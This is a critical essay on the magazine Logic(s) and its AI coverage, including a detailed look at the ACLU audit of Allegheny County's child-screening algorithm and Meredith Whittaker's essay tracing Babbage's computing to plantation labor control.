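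Another Logic writer described Invitation Homes, an American company that used machine learning to choose foreclosed houses to buy and rent out. The writer gave the usual explanation of the time for racism in software, which was that it came from "bad datasets" and that the biases of mostly white, male engineers made it worse.

Logic even discussed large language models a year before ChatGPT's release, when Abdurahman's Beacons essay summarized the paper at the center of Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google. The paper criticized such models for their energy use and for speeding the loss of marginalized languages. But Abdurahman went on to edit Logic(s), so her essay is better evidence of that magazine's approach to AI than of Logic's.

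### The word "AI"

In the handover statement, Abdurahman and Wang agreed with a Georgetown research center that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" hide which technology a writer means. In their description of issue 21, the editors more bluntly called "AI" a marketing term.

Reporters who call a system "AI" tell readers almost nothing about how it might go wrong, because the term covers systems as different as two that Logic(s) covered. A Pennsylvania county's tool for screening families multiplies each recorded fact about a family by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, a decades-old statistical method called logistic regression. DALL-E, made by OpenAI, produces pictures from written descriptions.

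The complaint that "AI" is a marketing term has weakened since 2022. It implies that the label overstates what the software can do, which is fair for a logistic regression but much less so for today's general-purpose models. Naming the exact technology also helps less than it did, because a single "language model" may now also write programs and interpret images. The editors did not avoid the term entirely. Abdurahman and Ghoshal wrote of "the AI hype cycle" on the contents page of issue 20.

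### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

*The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk* (Samant, Shemtov and colleagues, 2023), about the Pennsylvania tool, best followed the editors' advice. It began by describing the system the tool serves, in which American agencies investigate more than three million children a year and close most of the cases without finding maltreatment. Most investigations concern "neglect", a category broad enough to include ordinary poverty. According to the magazine's description, the article showed that Allegheny County had exaggerated both the tool's usefulness and the risk that families posed.

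The work came from a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit. A companion paper, the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, explains the method. When someone calls the county's hotline to allege neglect, the tool estimates the probability that the county will remove each child from home within two years. It converts the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and gives the household the highest score of any child in it. If that score is 18 or more and a child under 16 is involved, the county investigates unless a supervisor objects.

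The ACLU illustrated the problem with an invented family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the youngest, who has the lowest score, but the tool labels the whole family high risk. Even among people with the top score, the county removes fewer than half from their homes.

The county gave the researchers its records of referrals from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, and the weights the model used. They recalculated the scores under different rules and retrained the model without certain variables. Under the county's rule, the tool would have labeled 33 percent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households, a difference that household size did not explain.

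Some facts counted against a family forever, such as someone in the household having ever been in the county jail or eligible for public benefits. At least one of the benefits markers applied to 97 percent of Black households and 80 percent of others. The researchers found that these permanent markers hardly improved the predictions. They used AUC, a standard measure of the chance that a model ranks a child who was later removed above one who was not, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss. The model scored 0.739 with the markers and 0.737 without them.

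Records of mental health treatment could also raise a score. The researchers found that among people who matched on every other fact the model used, those whose alleged perpetrator had such a record scored up to three points higher. The Justice Department had also become concerned about the tool's effect on parents with disabilities, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2023).

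The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none when it published the paper. In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defended the tool in a review of research. Before 2016, without the tool, county screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. Once they had the scores, the gap between Black and white investigation rates in the highest-risk cases fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. In two studies of general referrals in Allegheny, the gap fell by 32 and 46 percent.

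The larger estimate came from an earlier version of a study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool, which is a reason for some caution. But the gap also halved in a randomized trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado.

Both sides can be right, because they measured different things. The ACLU looked at how the tool would have labeled families before the county began using it, while the county compared screeners' decisions before and after they had the labels. Screeners using a tool that flags Black households more often than others can still produce a smaller racial gap than they did without it, especially if they sometimes overrule it. The county and Logic(s) disagree more deeply about what to compare the tool with. The county compares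 it with its earlier practice, but Logic(s) wants to end family policing, so a fairer distribution of investigations would not satisfy its editors.

The tool also predicts what the agency will do, which may differ from what will happen to the child. According to the county's 2024 review, the model estimates the chance that a judge will order a removal. But on its undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the same score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". This is a serious mistake because critics of the system dispute whether removals correspond to harm.

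According to the page, the tool is still in use and the county has advised other places on building their own. Such tools may have less effect than either side expects. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers ignored middling scores and rarely changed their decisions to match the algorithm, though they didn't object to it on principle.

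The subject has since reached publications with a much broader audience. Defector, a site known mainly for sports, used "family policing", the name Logic(s) prefers for child welfare, in the headline *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026). Other activists and scholars also use the name, so its appearance there can't be credited to Logic(s).

### From plantations to Babbage

In *Origin Stories* (issue 19), Meredith Whittaker used the history of computing to examine its politics. She argued that Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, built into his machines methods of controlling workers that planters had developed to control enslaved people.

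Whittaker began with the plantations of the British West Indies, which historians now describe as modern industrial businesses. Their owners divided work into small tasks, set its pace and kept detailed records of each worker, often before factories did so on the same scale. Manuals and ready-made account books for planters circulated in Britain alongside books on factory management.

Babbage toured factories while he was working on his engines, and in 1832 he published a book on what he had learned. He told owners what to record about their workers, such as how fast they worked and how many a task required. He also pointed out that an owner who splits up a job can pay less for the easy parts. He thought that once a simple tool could do each part, someone could join the tools into a machine.

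Babbage applied the same reasoning to arithmetic. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony had read Adam Smith on the division of labor and sorted his staff into three ranks to produce enormous mathematical tables. A few mathematicians wrote the instructions. At the bottom, 60 to 80 clerks did the sums, many of them hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers in the Revolution. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the clerks' work. His later Analytical Engine, designed with Ada Lovelace, took its instructions from punched cards like those of the Jacquard loom, and one contemporary thought it could replace the middle rank as well.

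Babbage discussed de Prony's system in his own book, so the link between de Prony's clerks and the Difference Engine is solid. The evidence linking Babbage to plantations is much weaker. Whittaker showed that planters and Babbage wanted similar records, but people with similar problems can develop similar bookkeeping independently. She left open whether Babbage knew he was reusing plantation methods. Her main evidence that he followed the debate over slavery and labor is his citation of an article from December 1835, which came out three years after his book on factories and so cannot have influenced the book.

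Whittaker also called the printed output of Babbage's engines "unequivocally, a mechanism for worker surveillance". But Babbage had promised the government accurate navigational tables at a time when faulty ones were wrecking ships, which was reason enough to print the results. He finished neither engine, and Whittaker did not trace how his designs reached the engineers who built computers a century later. In one note, she also confuses the Analytical Engine's "store", which held the numbers, with its "mill", which did the calculating, an error that the technical consultants who joined the magazine in 2024 might have caught.

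Despite these objections, Babbage did see computing as a way to divide mental work and make it cheaper, and he thought about it from the owner's side. Whittaker concluded that putting well-meaning people in charge of such systems would not be enough, because control from above is part of the design. She also stated that factory work and slavery were not equivalent.

Historians of computing seem to have said very little about the essay. Troy Astarte, a computer science lecturer at Swansea University, recommended it to a mailing list for the field in a post also titled *Origin Stories*, calling it "a powerful argument" for considering race and labor in the origins of computing. Astarte also reminded members of the list's rules on discussing provocative pieces, and nobody replied to the post.

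### Race as a flaw or a foundation

In their description of issue 22, the editors of Logic(s) held that race helps to constitute AI models and is not a flaw that engineers can remove. They rejected bias auditing of the usual kind, in which an auditor compares a system's scores or errors across racial groups and its developers then adjust the data, variables or cutoffs until the gap shrinks. The reasoning behind most bias auditing is that if racism enters software through bad data, as Logic's writer on landlords thought, engineers should be able to reduce it by improving the data.

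The Allegheny study falls between these positions. It uses an auditor's methods but declines to say what would make the tool fair, and it warns that a model can pass fairness tests and still make an oppressive system worse. One of its results seems to support the editors. Among referrals involving five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Retraining it without the permanent markers reduced the gap only from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

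A more ordinary explanation, however, is that the remaining variables, such as earlier reports to the agency, may carry much of the same information. Researchers could test that by removing more of these variables, but it is hard to think of a measurement that would count against the editors' view. An audit also gives a family's lawyer something specific to challenge. The editors' argument is more useful earlier, when a county is deciding whether to build such a tool.

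### Generative models

Logic(s) published little about generative models, even in 2023, when the rest of the press covered them heavily. Judging by its contents pages, three original pieces are about these models, one in issue 19 and two in issue 20, or 8 percent of the total. About nine pieces in the same issues are about technology that governments, armies or employers use to watch and control people. The descriptions of later issues name too few articles to extend the count.

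According to the magazine's description, Şerife Wong's "The Origin of Clouds" contrasts DALL-E with tezhip, the Islamic art of book illumination, and discusses lineage and care. The contrast is presumably about where the images come from. An illuminator works in a tradition with known teachers, while DALL-E was trained on pictures whose makers its users cannot name.

Sun-ha Hong's "Seoul's Imported Prophets" was more about how people received AI than about the technology. Hong reported from AI Expo Korea 2023. In their editorial, Abdurahman and Ghoshal summarized his finding that South Koreans eager to "catch up" with modernity treated Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a godlike figure. The editors called the "technoprophet" a major American export. Hong also visited a performance space where artists asked the audience to think about local people displaced by new technology.

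Only "What Is a Language Model, and Why Should You Care?", in issue 20, set out to explain how the models work and what their limits are. The editors gave a short explanation in a note to the editorial. The software first splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. It then turns them into lists of numbers called embeddings, which reflect the words each one tends to appear near. This is still broadly right, but the note makes an embedding sound fixed. A language model keeps adjusting the numbers as it processes the surrounding text, so "bank" in a sentence about rivers ends up with different numbers from "bank" in one about loans.

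Readers should not rely on an explainer from December 2023 to learn what language models cannot do, because the models have since overcome many of the failures in mathematics, reasoning and programming that critics listed at the time. The magazine's arguments about power and labor do not go out of date in the same way. Julian Posada's article in Beacons on badly paid data labelers in Venezuela may need updating if companies have changed whom they hire or what they pay, but more capable models do not refute it.

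### Catastrophe

In their introduction to issue 19, the editors complained that technology journalism was uniformly gloomy and promised to replace "doomsday hand-wringing" with "Black joy". They did not mention AI there, though out of context the phrase could seem to criticize people who fear that AI will cause a disaster.

Abdurahman opened her essay in Beacons with the Franck Report of June 1945, in which Manhattan Project scientists urged the American government not to use the atomic bomb on Japan. They understood the weapon better than anyone, but they waited until it was nearly ready and then appealed to a government that was never going to listen. She thought the thousands of people who signed an open letter to Google after Gebru's dismissal had made the same mistake. She wrote that the technologies companies like Google were developing presented "major stakes for all of humanity",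 as nuclear weapons had, and that opposing them would take a mass movement.

The dangers she listed were concentrated power, deeper inequality and ecological damage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. She was skeptical of the clock because it presents catastrophe as a single future event. Drawing on SA Smythe and Bedour Alagraa, she described a catastrophe that began in 1492 and has never stopped.

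That is a good reason to ask whose disasters count, but past catastrophes do not rule out new ones. Abdurahman did not discuss whether people could lose control of an AI system, and none of the titles or descriptions in issues 19 and 20 suggests that Logic(s) covered this.
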